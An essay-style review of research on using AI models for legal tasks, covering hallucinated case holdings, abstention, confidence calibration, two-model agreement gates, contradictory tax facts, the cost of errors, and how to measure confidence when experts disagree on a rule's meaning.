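Lawyers who rely on AI models sometimes cite a real case for a point it does not support. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, points to a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). This mistake occurred in 933 of them.

Demir tested for it with CaseHOLD, a set of questions that other researchers built from US court opinions in 2021. When American judges cite a case, they often add its holding, the point of law that the court decided, in parentheses. CaseHOLD hides the holding and offers five options: the one the judge wrote and four similarly worded ones from other citations. Demir took all 5,314 test questions and added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is right. In 1,670 questions chosen at random, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similar one from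 another case, which made the sixth option correct. The replacements resembled the missing holdings about as closely as CaseHOLD's own wrong options do, so they did not stand out.

Six of the ten models in the test were generative, meaning that they write text. The other four were decision models, a new type that receives a passage, a question and a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. The company TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026, and by October a community index listed more than 170. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, give the general form. The model computes a score z for each option and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

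probability of option j = exp(z_j/T) / Σ exp(z/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the first option gets a probability of 0.67. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers this to 0.51 but doesn't change the order of the options. The model does all this in a single pass, while a generative model needs one pass for each token it writes. This makes decision models fast and cheap to run. TypeSafe also trains Jev to give probabilities that match how often its answers are right.

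The table shows seven of Demir's ten models.

| Model | Type | Right on the original test | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when a right one was listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
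| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

When none of the listed holdings was right, the generative models still chose one on 38% to 86% of questions. Jev did so least often, on 30%, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions where the correct holding was listed. A firm using Jev would pay people to look up many holdings that were already on the list.

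Accuracy on the original test poorly predicted how often a model would choose a wrong holding when the right one was missing. Gemini and pplx-decider were almost equally accurate, but pplx-decider made this error much more often. Training can even improve accuracy while making the error more common. Demir trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, once on Jev's probabilities and once on the correct answers. The version trained on the correct answers was more accurate, at 75% against 64%, but when no holding was right it still chose one in 38% of cases, compared with 31% for the other version.

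Instead of relying on a decision model's own choice, a firm can set a threshold on the probability the model gives to "none". That probability separated questions with and without a right holding fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.89. When the threshold was set so that pplx-decider wrongly abstained as rarely as Gemini, it recognised 58% of the questions with no right holding. Gemini, the best generative model, recognised 62% but cost about 55 times as much. Both pplx-decider and d1-ultra beat the other five generative models on the same comparison.

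The models may have seen these court opinions in training. Gemini chose the right holding 74% of the time when given only the citation, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But when Demir replaced the case names and citations with invented ones, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 points across the ten models, so they did not depend heavily on recognising the case. Demir also decided how often the right holding would be missing, which is a more serious limit. If the right holding were missing in 5% of questions instead of 31%, Gemini's wrong citations would fall from about 19% of all questions to about 11%.

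### Confidence that the model states

In a pilot study on 1,000 of the questions, Demir asked the generative model GPT-6 Luna to give its confidence in each answer. When no holding was right, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91 in those wrong choices. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions.

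Even so, a threshold of 0.90 on these scores reduced wrong choices to about the level Demir reached by letting a decision model veto answers when it gave "none" a high probability. With an average of 0.91, many wrong answers could still fall just below 0.90. Demir does not report how many right answers the threshold also blocked, and points out that such a threshold has to be found using cases with known answers.

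Overconfidence of this kind is common. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic questions from the US law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and mostly underconfident on easier science questions.

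A test with known odds showed the same pattern. The researchers asked each model to guess the age at which a person of a given age and sex would die, and to estimate the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. They calculated the true probability from official life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average estimate was 34%, while the true figure was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. A compliance agent with this fault would act on too many hard cases and escalate too many easy ones, and moving a single threshold could not correct both errors.

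Models also round their confidence figures. In the life-expectancy test, 91% of the figures from models without special training in reasoning were multiples of five. An agent that reports only such figures cannot report a confidence between 0.95 and 1.00, where the threshold in the previous section's $3,000 example falls.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, suggest that a model may contain better information about its errors than its stated confidence reflects. They studied three small open models. They could predict fairly well how often one model would answer a question correctly (a correlation of 0.80) from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the question. The activation pattern associated with high stated confidence was almost unrelated to the pattern that predicted accuracy. When the model had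 to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the two patterns pointed in opposite directions. They improved calibration four- to sevenfold by adjusting the activations so that the model's stated confidence followed its internal estimate of accuracy.

Most firms can't alter the activations of a commercial model, but they can ask for confidence in a separate call. Demir's pilot collected the answer and the confidence together, the arrangement that worked worse in these small models. A firm would have to test whether separating them helps a much larger model on legal questions.

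### Whether reasoning helps

Developers train many models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This makes them better at mathematics, but Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that it made them worse at noticing that a question has no answer. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some of which lack a necessary fact or rest on a false assumption. Two models with added reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Giving them more room to reason generally raised their accuracy, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of their final answer. A prompt that listed the situations in which to abstain helped considerably.

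Michael and colleagues found an advantage for reasoning models in the life-expectancy test, where confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true odds for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. This is compatible with the AbstentionBench finding because the tasks differ. A life-expectancy question always has an answer, and the margin in the question indicates how hard it is, while AbstentionBench requires the model to detect that something is missing. An agent could therefore be good at scoring its answers but bad at detecting when it should not give one.

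The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Demir tested newer models, but at the lowest reasoning setting available. Neither study shows how well a current model abstains when it has plenty of time to reason.

### How far to trust a decision model's probabilities

Decision models seem well suited to escalation because they return a number that a program can compare directly with a threshold, but they differ widely. *General Decision Models* (2026), a benchmark comparison, found that the accuracy of eight of them ranged from 62% to 83% on a sample of 200 CaseHOLD questions. *MMDM* (2026), another benchmark, found that a threshold that is reliable for one model can be too permissive for another, and that the more accurate of two models can be less well calibrated.

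Even the field labelled "confidence" needs care. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven open decision models and found that this field is only a rescaling of the highest probability, with no separate estimate of uncertainty behind it. Brom and Weigang give Jev's formula. If there are k options and the highest probability is p, then

confidence = (kp − 1)/(k − 1)

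On a yes-or-no question, a probability of 0.90 becomes a confidence of 0.80. On a question with six options, it becomes 0.88. A firm that requires a confidence of 0.90 therefore requires a probability of 0.95 on the first question and about 0.92 on the second. Another model, Laya, calculates confidence differently, so a firm that changes models can change the probability it requires without realising it.

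The form of the question can matter even more. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on questions whose exact probabilities follow from the text. For example, if a bag holds 20 tokens and 12 are red, the chance of drawing a red one is 0.60. A decision counted as wrong if the model's probability and the exact one fell on opposite sides of a threshold. GPT-6 Luna was wrong in 0.1% of decisions with yes-or-no questions and 16.5% with multiple-choice questions. A rule that ignored the text and gave every option the same probability was wrong in 13.9%. Three of the 13 systems did worse than that rule with both kinds of question.

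Demir used only multiple-choice questions, and GPT-6 Luna Decisions had the lowest accuracy of the four decision models. A result about coloured tokens suggests that the model might have done better with a separate yes-or-no question for each holding, but that result is weak evidence about case law.

Results also change over time. Zhou and colleagues found that Jev's average error on multiple-choice questions about the bags fell from 0.210 in version 1.13 to 0.037 in version 1.14, so a threshold fitted to the old version would no longer be right. When they put the same questions to d1-ultra again after about 11 days, 6.5% of its threshold decisions changed, even though the model name was the same. A firm therefore has to repeat its calibration check from time to time, even if the supplier announces no update.

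Asking several questions in one request saves money, but Delaunay found that it can change some models' answers. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) examines the same risk in contract review, where the answer about one clause should stay correct whether or not the request includes questions about other clauses. A compliance agent that checks all of a rule's predicates in one request runs this risk with every case.

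The statistical bounds from the previous section help with some of these problems. Brom and Weigang compared them with simply choosing a threshold whose observed accuracy met the target. Over 190 evaluations, the simple method missed the target accuracy in 147, while a method with a proper bound missed it in none. On newly collected questions, however, even the bounded methods missed the target in two of six cases. When the researchers calibrated Jev in English for 95% accuracy and then used it in 51 other language settings, it reached 95% in only eight.

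A medical test, reported in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), resembles Demir's more closely. When the right diagnosis was not on the list, a threshold of 0.90 would still have let through a wrong diagnosis from six of the nine model set-ups, though the test used only 52 cases. Calibration on examination questions also did not carry over to descriptions of patients, even though both came from the same medical specialty. A compliance agent that is well calibrated on questions about reporting deadlines may likewise be badly calibrated on conflicts of interest.

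### Requiring two models to agree

A second model can catch some of the first one's mistakes. In Demir's agreement gate, the system accepts a generative model's answer only if a decision model chose the same option, and sends all other questions to a person. Demir tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with pplx-decider on 3,720 questions. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews, in which the right holding was among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added about 1% to the cost of running the first.

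These figures understate the work left for people, because Demir counts a question as correctly handled if it had no right holding and the system cited nothing, even though someone would still have to find the missing authority. With the gate, between 35% and 41% of all questions would end without a citation, compared with about 22% for Gemini alone. The remaining citations would also need checking, because roughly 15% were still wrong with the gate, compared with about 24% without it.

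Per 100 questions, the gate prevents nine wrong citations but adds about ten unnecessary reviews, so on Demir's scoring it is worthwhile once a wrong citation costs about 10% more than a review. Demir knew of no measured cost ratio for legal research and tried several. When a wrong citation cost ten times as much as a review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to people and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. In the $3,000 example the ratio is 50, so a firm would want a much stricter policy than this gate.

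An agreement gate lets a wrong answer through when both models make the same mistake. One of Demir's questions concerned *In re Bernal*, a case decided by a US appeals court in 2000. With the correct holding removed from the options, all six generative models chose the same wrong one, so a gate made of any two of them would have let it through. Three of the four decision models correctly chose "none". *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early research on decision models, reports the same limit in systems that pass uncertain cases to a stronger model, which recovers little if it shares the first model's errors. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that taking a vote across different orderings of the options could not expose a mistake that Jev made in every order. When a firm picks a second model, that model's accuracy therefore matters less than whether it errs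 on different cases from the first.

### Missing and contradictory facts in tax cases

SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment) is a set of invented tax cases that researchers published in 2020 along with nine sections of the US federal tax code. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) made flawed versions of 91 of these cases. In 78 versions, they removed a number needed for the calculation, such as the taxpayer's income. In 108 others, they added a sentence that contradicted a stated fact about marriage, filing status or dependants.

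In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and filed separately from her spouse, Bob, so she owed $6,621. The contradictory version also states that they filed jointly. GPT-5 mini declined to answer when the case omitted Alice's income, but it answered $6,621 to the contradictory version without flagging the contradiction.

The researchers told six models to return the tax owed, or nothing if the facts did not determine it. Four of the models came within 10% of the right amount on 89% to 97% of the sound cases. These four usually declined to answer when a number was missing, though Qwen3.7-Plus often answered $0. They rarely declined when the facts conflicted, and in 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases they gave the answer to the original case without warning.

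The same models could find most of the contradictions when asked to look for them. In a separate call, each model received the same statute, facts and question, and had to say only whether a fact was missing or two facts conflicted. Sadowski and Chudziak then built a contradiction gate, which withholds the answer whenever the model reports a conflict in this separate call.

| Model | Declined, number missing | Declined, facts in conflict | Declined, facts in conflict, with the gate | Accuracy lost on sound cases |
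|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 1% | 77% | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27% | 15% | 78% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 5% | 80% | 0.0 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 0% | 83% | 4.0 points |

The other two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got only 30% and 18% of the sound cases right, perhaps because they had to return a single number without working through the arithmetic. The gate still raised the share of contradictory cases they declined, from 7% to 71% for GPT-5.2 and from 43% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

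Nobody knows exactly why the models miss a conflict while solving a problem. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number stops the calculation, whereas a contradiction gives the model two usable values, and it continues with one of them. When the researchers repeated the calculation and treated disagreement among three runs as a warning, they caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. Most of the models ran with little or no randomness, so more varied sampling might catch more.

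The cost of the gate depends on how common contradictions are. Suppose 10 of a firm's 1,000 cases contain one. In the experiment, GPT-5 mini found 77% of the contradictions and wrongly reported one in 5.5% of the sound cases. At those rates, it would flag about 62 of the firm's cases, of which only about eight would contain a real contradiction. Reviewing all 62 at $60 each would cost $3,720, so in the $3,000 example the gate would pay for itself if it prevented two errors.

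The verification call was much less useful for detecting missing facts. It flagged something as missing in 80% of the sound cases, often because the case did not mention the taxpayer's age or possible deductions. A firm that escalated every case flagged this way would send most of its sound cases to people. Sadowski and Chudziak's gate therefore acts only when the call flags a conflict.

### What a wrong answer costs

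Most legal benchmarks count every error equally. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, instead estimated what each error would cost in money, using the 100 SARA cases that ask for an amount of tax. Their charges follow the penalties in US tax law, simplified:

| Result | Charge | Example, if the true tax is $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
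| Tax too high | The whole excess | An answer of $43,000 costs $3,000 |
| Tax slightly too low | Nothing | An answer of $37,000 costs nothing |
| Tax much too low | 20% of the shortfall | An answer of $32,000 costs $1,600 |
| No answer | $270 | The taxpayer pays $270 for ordinary filing |

"Much too low" means short by more than $5,000 or 10% of the true tax, whichever is larger. The $270 is what an American spends on average to file a tax return. The break-even price is the average charge over all the cases. It is the least a firm could bill per case without losing money if it paid for its system's mistakes and for a human expert whenever the system declined. The break-even price leaves out the cost of running the model, which was under $1 per question. A system that always declined would have a break-even price of $270.

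When OpenAI's o3 calculated the tax directly, it got 56 cases right and 44 wrong, which gave a break-even price of $6,432. In a second set-up, o3 translated the rules and facts into a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, and a separate engine ran it. If the program failed or took longer than ten seconds, the system gave no answer. This set-up got 75 cases right and 15 wrong and left 10 unanswered, which gave a break-even price of $47.

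Most of that saving came from smaller errors. The ten refusals added $27 to the average price, and the 15 wrong answers added about $20, which works out to $136 per wrong answer. The 44 wrong answers in the direct set-up cost about $14,600 each. If o3's errors had stayed that large, 15 of them would have added more than $2,000 to the average price. The price depends on the size of the errors as well as their number. R1-32b, a much smaller model, got 62 cases wrong when it answered directly, but its price was only $505.

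A model can also make large errors when it writes a program. Llama-70b declined 56 cases because its programs failed to run. The programs that did run gave 43 wrong answers, some so far off that the model's price came to about $252,000. With only 100 cases, a few extreme errors can dominate an average like this one, and its margin of error was larger than the average itself.

An extra check can also make a system more expensive. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted o3's answer only if two of its programs produced the same amount, wrong answers fell from 15 to 9, but refusals rose from 10 to 26 and the price rose from $47 to $78. A typical error from these programs cost less than the $270 for an expert, so deferring to avoid one cost more than it saved, as the basic cost rule predicts.

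The lowest price was $15.78, from GPT-5 when it was given a correct, hand-written Prolog translation of the statutes and translated only the facts of each case. It got 86 cases right and 9 wrong and declined 5. The paper's discussion gives this price for a version that required two matching answers, but its table of results gives $29.28 for that version. GPT-4.1 made no errors in one set-up with the hand-written translation, but it declined 53 cases and its price was $143.

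Newer models have superseded all of these, so the prices don't show what an agent would cost today. The charges also favour the systems, because the researchers assumed that relying on an AI system to prepare a return is not in itself negligence, which the same law can penalise.

### What an answer key leaves out

The tax experiments used SARA, whose statutes had already been edited to make them unambiguous. A high score on SARA shows that a model can apply clear rules, but not how it handles unclear ones. In CaseHOLD, the answer key records the holding that one judge wrote, and even the spoiled questions have a correct answer, "none". These tests therefore cover the kinds of doubt that a look-up can resolve, such as missing facts or law that the model doesn't know, but not a vague word or a gap in a rule, where a person has to decide.

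Sadowski and Chudziak's test still included some unclear law. The strong models found 95% to 97% of the contradictions about filing status, where a couple cannot file both jointly and separately in the same year, but only 30% to 59% of those about dependants. In the dependant cases, the text states that a taxpayer has a child but no dependants. Both can be true, because a child must meet legal tests of age, residence and support to count as a dependant. The answer key treats every one of these cases as a contradiction, so a model can lose marks for reading the law carefully. The researchers accept that many of the apparent misses may not be failures.

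The same difficulty affects calibration. For a standard such as "material", a firm can only measure how often its agent agrees with particular people, so the firm could not infer from good calibration on CaseHOLD what a score of 0.90 means for that standard.

One experiment on regulatory obligations suggests that a model's stated confidence may barely fall as cases become less clear. *Penumbra* (2026) used 77 purpose-written responses to eleven obligations, some clearly compliant, some more guarded and some borderline. A model's average confidence in its judgements was 0.935 for the clear responses, 0.929 for the guarded ones and 0.928 for the borderline ones, so no threshold could have picked out the borderline cases. Disagreement between two separately prompted models was more informative, rising from 0% on the clear responses to 3% on the guarded ones and 9% on the borderline ones. But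 a gate that escalated only disagreements would still have let through the 91% of borderline responses on which the models agreed.

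## Experiments on text whose meaning is disputed

Suppose the firm in the conflict case shows the rule and the facts to ten experienced securities lawyers. They agree on what happened and know the same case law. Seven conclude that the brother's sales job is a material conflict, so the firm must notify its clients, and three conclude that it isn't. The compliance agent also concludes that the firm must notify them, with 70% confidence. Whether 70% is right depends on what the number is supposed to measure, and there are at least three serious answers.

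### Three accounts of what confidence measures

On the best-reading account, a rule has a correct reading even when lawyers dispute it, and confidence is the chance that the agent has found that reading. Judges write as if this were true, giving reasons why one reading is right even when colleagues dissent. In contract law, for example, courts generally aim to give the parties what they intended when they made the contract, as Arbel and Hoffman (2026) note in *Generative Gap Filling*. Where the parties did agree on something, their intention is a fact, even if it is hard to prove.

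If there is a best reading, the ten lawyers' votes are only evidence about it, and a seven-to-three split can support almost any level of confidence, depending on how accurate and independent the lawyers are. Suppose the two readings start out equally likely, each lawyer has a 70% chance of picking the right one, and they err independently. The odds that the majority is right are then (0.7/0.3)⁷⁻³, or about 30 to 1, so the agent should report 97% confidence in the majority's reading. If each lawyer has only a 60% chance of being right, it should report 84%. If the seven all took their view from one textbook, they count as roughly one vote against three, and the minority is probably right.

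On the spread-of-opinion account, 70% is right because seven of ten experts agree. A firm can check this number without waiting years for a court, and a reviewer can infer from it that about three colleagues in ten would contest the answer. For some questions, the legal test may itself depend on public opinion. American courts often look for the ordinary meaning of a word, and Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during oral argument that the most useful way to find it would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Engel and McAdams (2024) tested ChatGPT as a source of evidence on statutory terms and argued that a distribution of replies is more useful than the single "best" one. The weakness of this account is that the number depends on whom the firm asks. Ten lawyers who defend banks could easily split differently from ten former regulators.

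On the authority account, a disputed text has no correct reading for a model's confidence to match until someone with the power to decide has chosen one. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that legal meaning has no accessible ground truth to test a model against. The legal scholar Robert Cover, whom Arbel and Hoffman cite, thought that courts choose among several real meanings and eliminate the rest, and that a reading becomes law only when someone commits to living by it. If that is right, a confidence of 70% means that seven of ten lawyers accept a reading, but it doesn't authorize anyone to act on it. The majority's support doesn't help the firm if one of the three dissenters runs enforcement at the regulator.

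Authorities eventually decide some disputes, so a firm can compare its agent's old forecasts with their decisions. But disputes with a predictable outcome tend to settle, as Arbel and Hoffman point out, so the decided ones are probably harder than average. An agent's record on them would understate its accuracy on everyday cases.

### Asking models what ordinary people mean

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about a contractor's insurance. Newsom reasoned that models learn from such a wide range of text that they can predict how ordinary people use words. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 138 short disputes based on real insurance policies. In one, a driver whose policy covers damage to "car accessories" claims for a navigation system damaged in an accident.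 More than 1,300 people had judged the disputes for an earlier study, with about 30 judging each one.

The researchers put every dispute to GPT-4 and 14 open models, most of them trained to do little more than predict text and follow instructions. They worded each question in nine ways. In the simplest, they asked whether the insurance covered the policyholder, "yes or no". In others, they reversed the order of the answers, offered lettered options or asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In the most complicated, they asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the policyholder was *not* covered.

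The table shows five of them. R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's probabilities account for, using whichever wording fitted best.

| Model | "Covered", plain wording | Same answer in at least 7 of 9 wordings | Best R² | Predicted the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 of 138 | 125 of 138 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama-70B, instruction-tuned | 59 | 80 | 0.52 | 79% |
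| Ministral-8B, instruction-tuned | 75 | 49 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama-8B, instruction-tuned | 0 | 93 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Llama-1B, instruction-tuned | 138 | 0 | 0.01 | 38% |

Each model was asked about each dispute in nine wordings, and its answer changed at least once in all but nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. This is a very strict test. Four of the wordings, three of them built on disagreement or negation, produced 67% of the minority answers, and people find double negatives hard too. GPT-4's answers were far more consistent than those of the smaller models.

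Consistency alone is little evidence that a model judges disputes well. With the plain wording, three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes, and a firm that checked only for consistency would have rated them highly.

The comparison with people directly tests the spread-of-opinion account, since it sets a model's probability beside the share of people who gave the same answer. GPT-4's 83% agreement with the majority is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time, and because the researchers already had the human answers when they chose the cut-off for GPT-4's score. GPT-4's probabilities were also too extreme. On the researchers' fitted line, when GPT-4 put nearly all its probability on "covered", only about 80% of people agreed, and when it put nearly all on "not covered", about 30% of people still answered "covered".

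Some errors were much worse. In one dispute, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. No threshold would have caught this error, because the score was high.

These models are old, and newer ones give more consistent answers. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up in which GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, but its answers still correlated poorly with human opinion. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes similar results and warns that even the best models can give an implausible answer when they must answer yes or no.

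How much rewording matters also depends on the question. In a 2025 experiment, the law professor Jonathan Choi had a model write 2,000 rewordings of each of five contract disputes. Arbel and Hoffman calculated from the published figures how often GPT-4.1's verdict would change. In two disputes it was at most 3% of the time, and in a third between 2% and 9%. In the other two it could be anywhere from 28% to 52%. A firm could test its agent with a dozen rewordings for each rule. If the answer changes for one rule but stays the same for most others, a person should probably look at how that rule is worded.

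### Asking models what the parties wrote

To create disputes with a known right answer, Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had agreed on, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. They asked readers to predict the outcome from the rest of the document and checked the predictions against the hidden clause.

One contract was between a talent agency and a rapper about to tour Europe. In the test dispute, the rapper slips and falls shortly before a concert and has to cancel. Readers chose among four answers to whether the agency still gets its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its full commission unless the agency's own gross negligence caused the show to fail. Under another clause, which readers could see, a cancellation did not affect the right to commission, but that clause did not specify how much was due or whether there were exceptions.

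The other two contracts concerned a law firm's fee and a tea company's order for bottles. Across the three contracts, 465 members of the public chose the right answer 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A group of 48 lawyers and judges, with a median of 18.5 years in practice, were right 59% of the time, not a statistically significant difference from the public. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, averaged 88%.

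A follow-up question covered the limits of the hidden clause, such as when the agency would lose its commission. About 26% of people and 54% of model runs got both questions right. In the bottle dispute, the models answered the main question correctly in 84 runs but got the follow-up wrong in all of them. In 81 of those runs they chose the same wrong price, which appeared prominently at the start of the contract. Agreement among the models was therefore not a reliable sign of accuracy in this dispute.

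Models might do well just by relying on the usual terms of such contracts, so Arbel and Hoffman varied the test. They also repeated it with 119 recent commercial contracts, most filed in 2026.

| Test | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three original contracts | 88% |
| Title only, no contract | 68% |
| Contracts rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| 119 recent contracts | 87% |
| – hidden clause follows the usual arrangement | 94% |
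| – hidden clause reverses it | 60% |

The models used the text, since their accuracy fell without it, but much of their success came from knowing what is normal. They were right 98% of the time on promissory notes, which are highly standardised, and 61% of the time on clauses about who compensates whom for losses, which parties often negotiate individually. The comparison between usual and unusual clauses is only suggestive, because a model sorted them.

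Lawyers made the same kind of mistake in the bottle dispute. They did worse than the public because many assumed that the buyer had to pay only for signed purchase orders. That arrangement is sensible and probably the industry's default, but these parties had based the duty to pay on forecasts. An unusual rule is therefore poorly suited to automatic action, even when the agent and an experienced reviewer agree on its meaning.

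### Why both results can be right

The experiments use different models and also measure different things. The insurance study compared models' answers with what a population thinks a word means, and the contract study compared them with what two particular parties had agreed. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. In the talent-agency dispute, only 32% of the public found the right answer, so a model that reproduced public opinion perfectly would have failed. Conversely, no hidden clause could show whether a leaking tub of paint is an "internal source" of water.

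The models also had different evidence to work with. A contract's clauses depend on one another, so the price and the termination rules offer clues to a missing term. For the insurance questions, the model received a definition and a few sentences of facts, and had to choose immediately between two answers.

Whether a compliance agent's task resembles the contract test depends on why the rule is silent or vague. Arbel and Hoffman distinguish three reasons why parties leave something out: they disagreed and put off resolving it, they agreed but thought it not worth writing down, or they never thought of it. If the parties disagreed, there is no shared intention to recover, and Arbel and Hoffman say we can learn little about such cases from their results. Legislators and regulators also leave words vague when they cannot agree. If a committee wrote "material" because its members could not settle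 on a figure, an agent cannot work out an agreed figure from the rest of the rule.

So the best-reading account seems right for gaps whose answer follows from the rest of the document, and the authority account for deliberate compromises. To find out which of its rules behave like the contracts, a firm could give the agent a rule and a question that the regulator has publicly answered, hide the answer, and compare the agent's prediction with it. The answers would have to be newer than the model's training data. Arbel and Hoffman ran a similar check on two models with known cut-off dates and found that they did as well on contracts filed after those dates. A score calibrated this way would still apply only to questions that the regulator had been willing to answer.

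### Do models notice when experts split?

If an agent's confidence should match the spread of opinion, the agent has to be able to detect that spread. In an early test in 2023, researchers gave InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the same kind of insurance dispute. It overestimated how much people agreed, although giving it a few worked examples helped.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Three annotators with legal training answered 14 questions about the legal philosophy of each opinion, such as whether it leaned towards natural law, and could answer "hard to say". Any two of them agreed 69% of the time. Ten models chose "hard to say" more often on the questions that divided the annotators, as a compliance officer would hope.

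The models were much worse at seeing both sides of the cases themselves. Given only the facts and the legal question, they sided with the Court about 91% of the time, although every case had divided the justices. This may be partly because they remembered well-known decisions. But the researchers also described a justice's general outlook, without a name, and asked how that justice would answer. The models were right 83% of the time for justices in the majority but only 41% of the time for dissenters, below the 50% expected by chance. An agent may therefore give the winning argument fluently but misjudge how many competent people would reject it.

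These results record choices rather than confidence scores, so they are only indirect evidence of how an agent's confidence score would change on disputed text. The regulatory experiment *Penumbra*, described earlier, did record confidence and found that it barely fell on borderline cases.

Repeated sampling also understates disagreement. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models for 25 "reasonable" quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They asked each model 20 times and compared the answers with those of about 250 people. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models' answers also tended to favour companies and the government, and were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated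 people. If an agent answers "24 hours" all 20 times, that is weak evidence that people agree on 24 hours.

Models pick up something about how people judge. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models judging carelessness, like people, give more weight to what others usually do than to what would be economically efficient. Arbel and Hoffman calculated from Choi's data that the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average of the crowd, while three models' answers were 20 to 24 points away. One model is therefore about as good a gauge of public opinion as one member of the public, and one such answer is not enough to base a 90% threshold on.

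### Why one more reviewer doesn't help

Suppose none of these problems exists, and the agent in the conflict case has learned exactly how securities lawyers read the rule. It gives a 70% probability that the rule applies because seven in ten of them would apply it. With a threshold of 90%, it escalates this case and every later one like it.

The reviewer who gets the case adds an eleventh lawyer's opinion. If the reviewer thinks the duty applies, the tally is eight out of eleven, or 73%. If not, it is seven out of eleven, or 64%. The share would reach 90% only after 20 votes in a row for the duty, starting with the reviewer's. The reviewer's decision settles what to do about one client but leaves the law as unsettled as before, so the next such case will enter the queue with the same score.

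Case-by-case review also produces inconsistent results. If reviewers split seven to three and cases reach them at random, two clients with identical facts have a 42% chance of getting opposite decisions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

Review can make the firm's results worse. Suppose an examiner from the regulator later checks the file, and examiners split in the same way as the lawyers. An agent that always follows the majority will disagree with the examiner 30% of the time. A randomly chosen reviewer will disagree with the examiner 42% of the time, and the firm also pays $60 for the review. Here too, review helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the agent on these cases. That may well be true of a reviewer who knows of an unpublished ruling or has dealt with this regulator before, but not of one who only rereads the same text.

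Irrelevant facts can also influence experts. Arbel and Hoffman cite a 2016 experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who gave US federal judges the same case file but varied legally irrelevant details of the defendant's identity. Those details changed the rate at which the judges upheld the conviction by 45 percentage points, while a weak precedent had no detectable effect.

Adding models instead of people does not remove the errors that models share. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested panels of models on questions with known answers. Unanimous panels were right only about 77% of the time on graduate-level science and 70% on a broad test of knowledge, because the models had learned the same mistaken conventions. In the contract study, all six models got the same five of 119 contracts wrong, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. Models share errors even on questions with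 known answers, so their agreement can hardly settle a question that a regulator has not yet decided.

### Escalating the reading instead of the case

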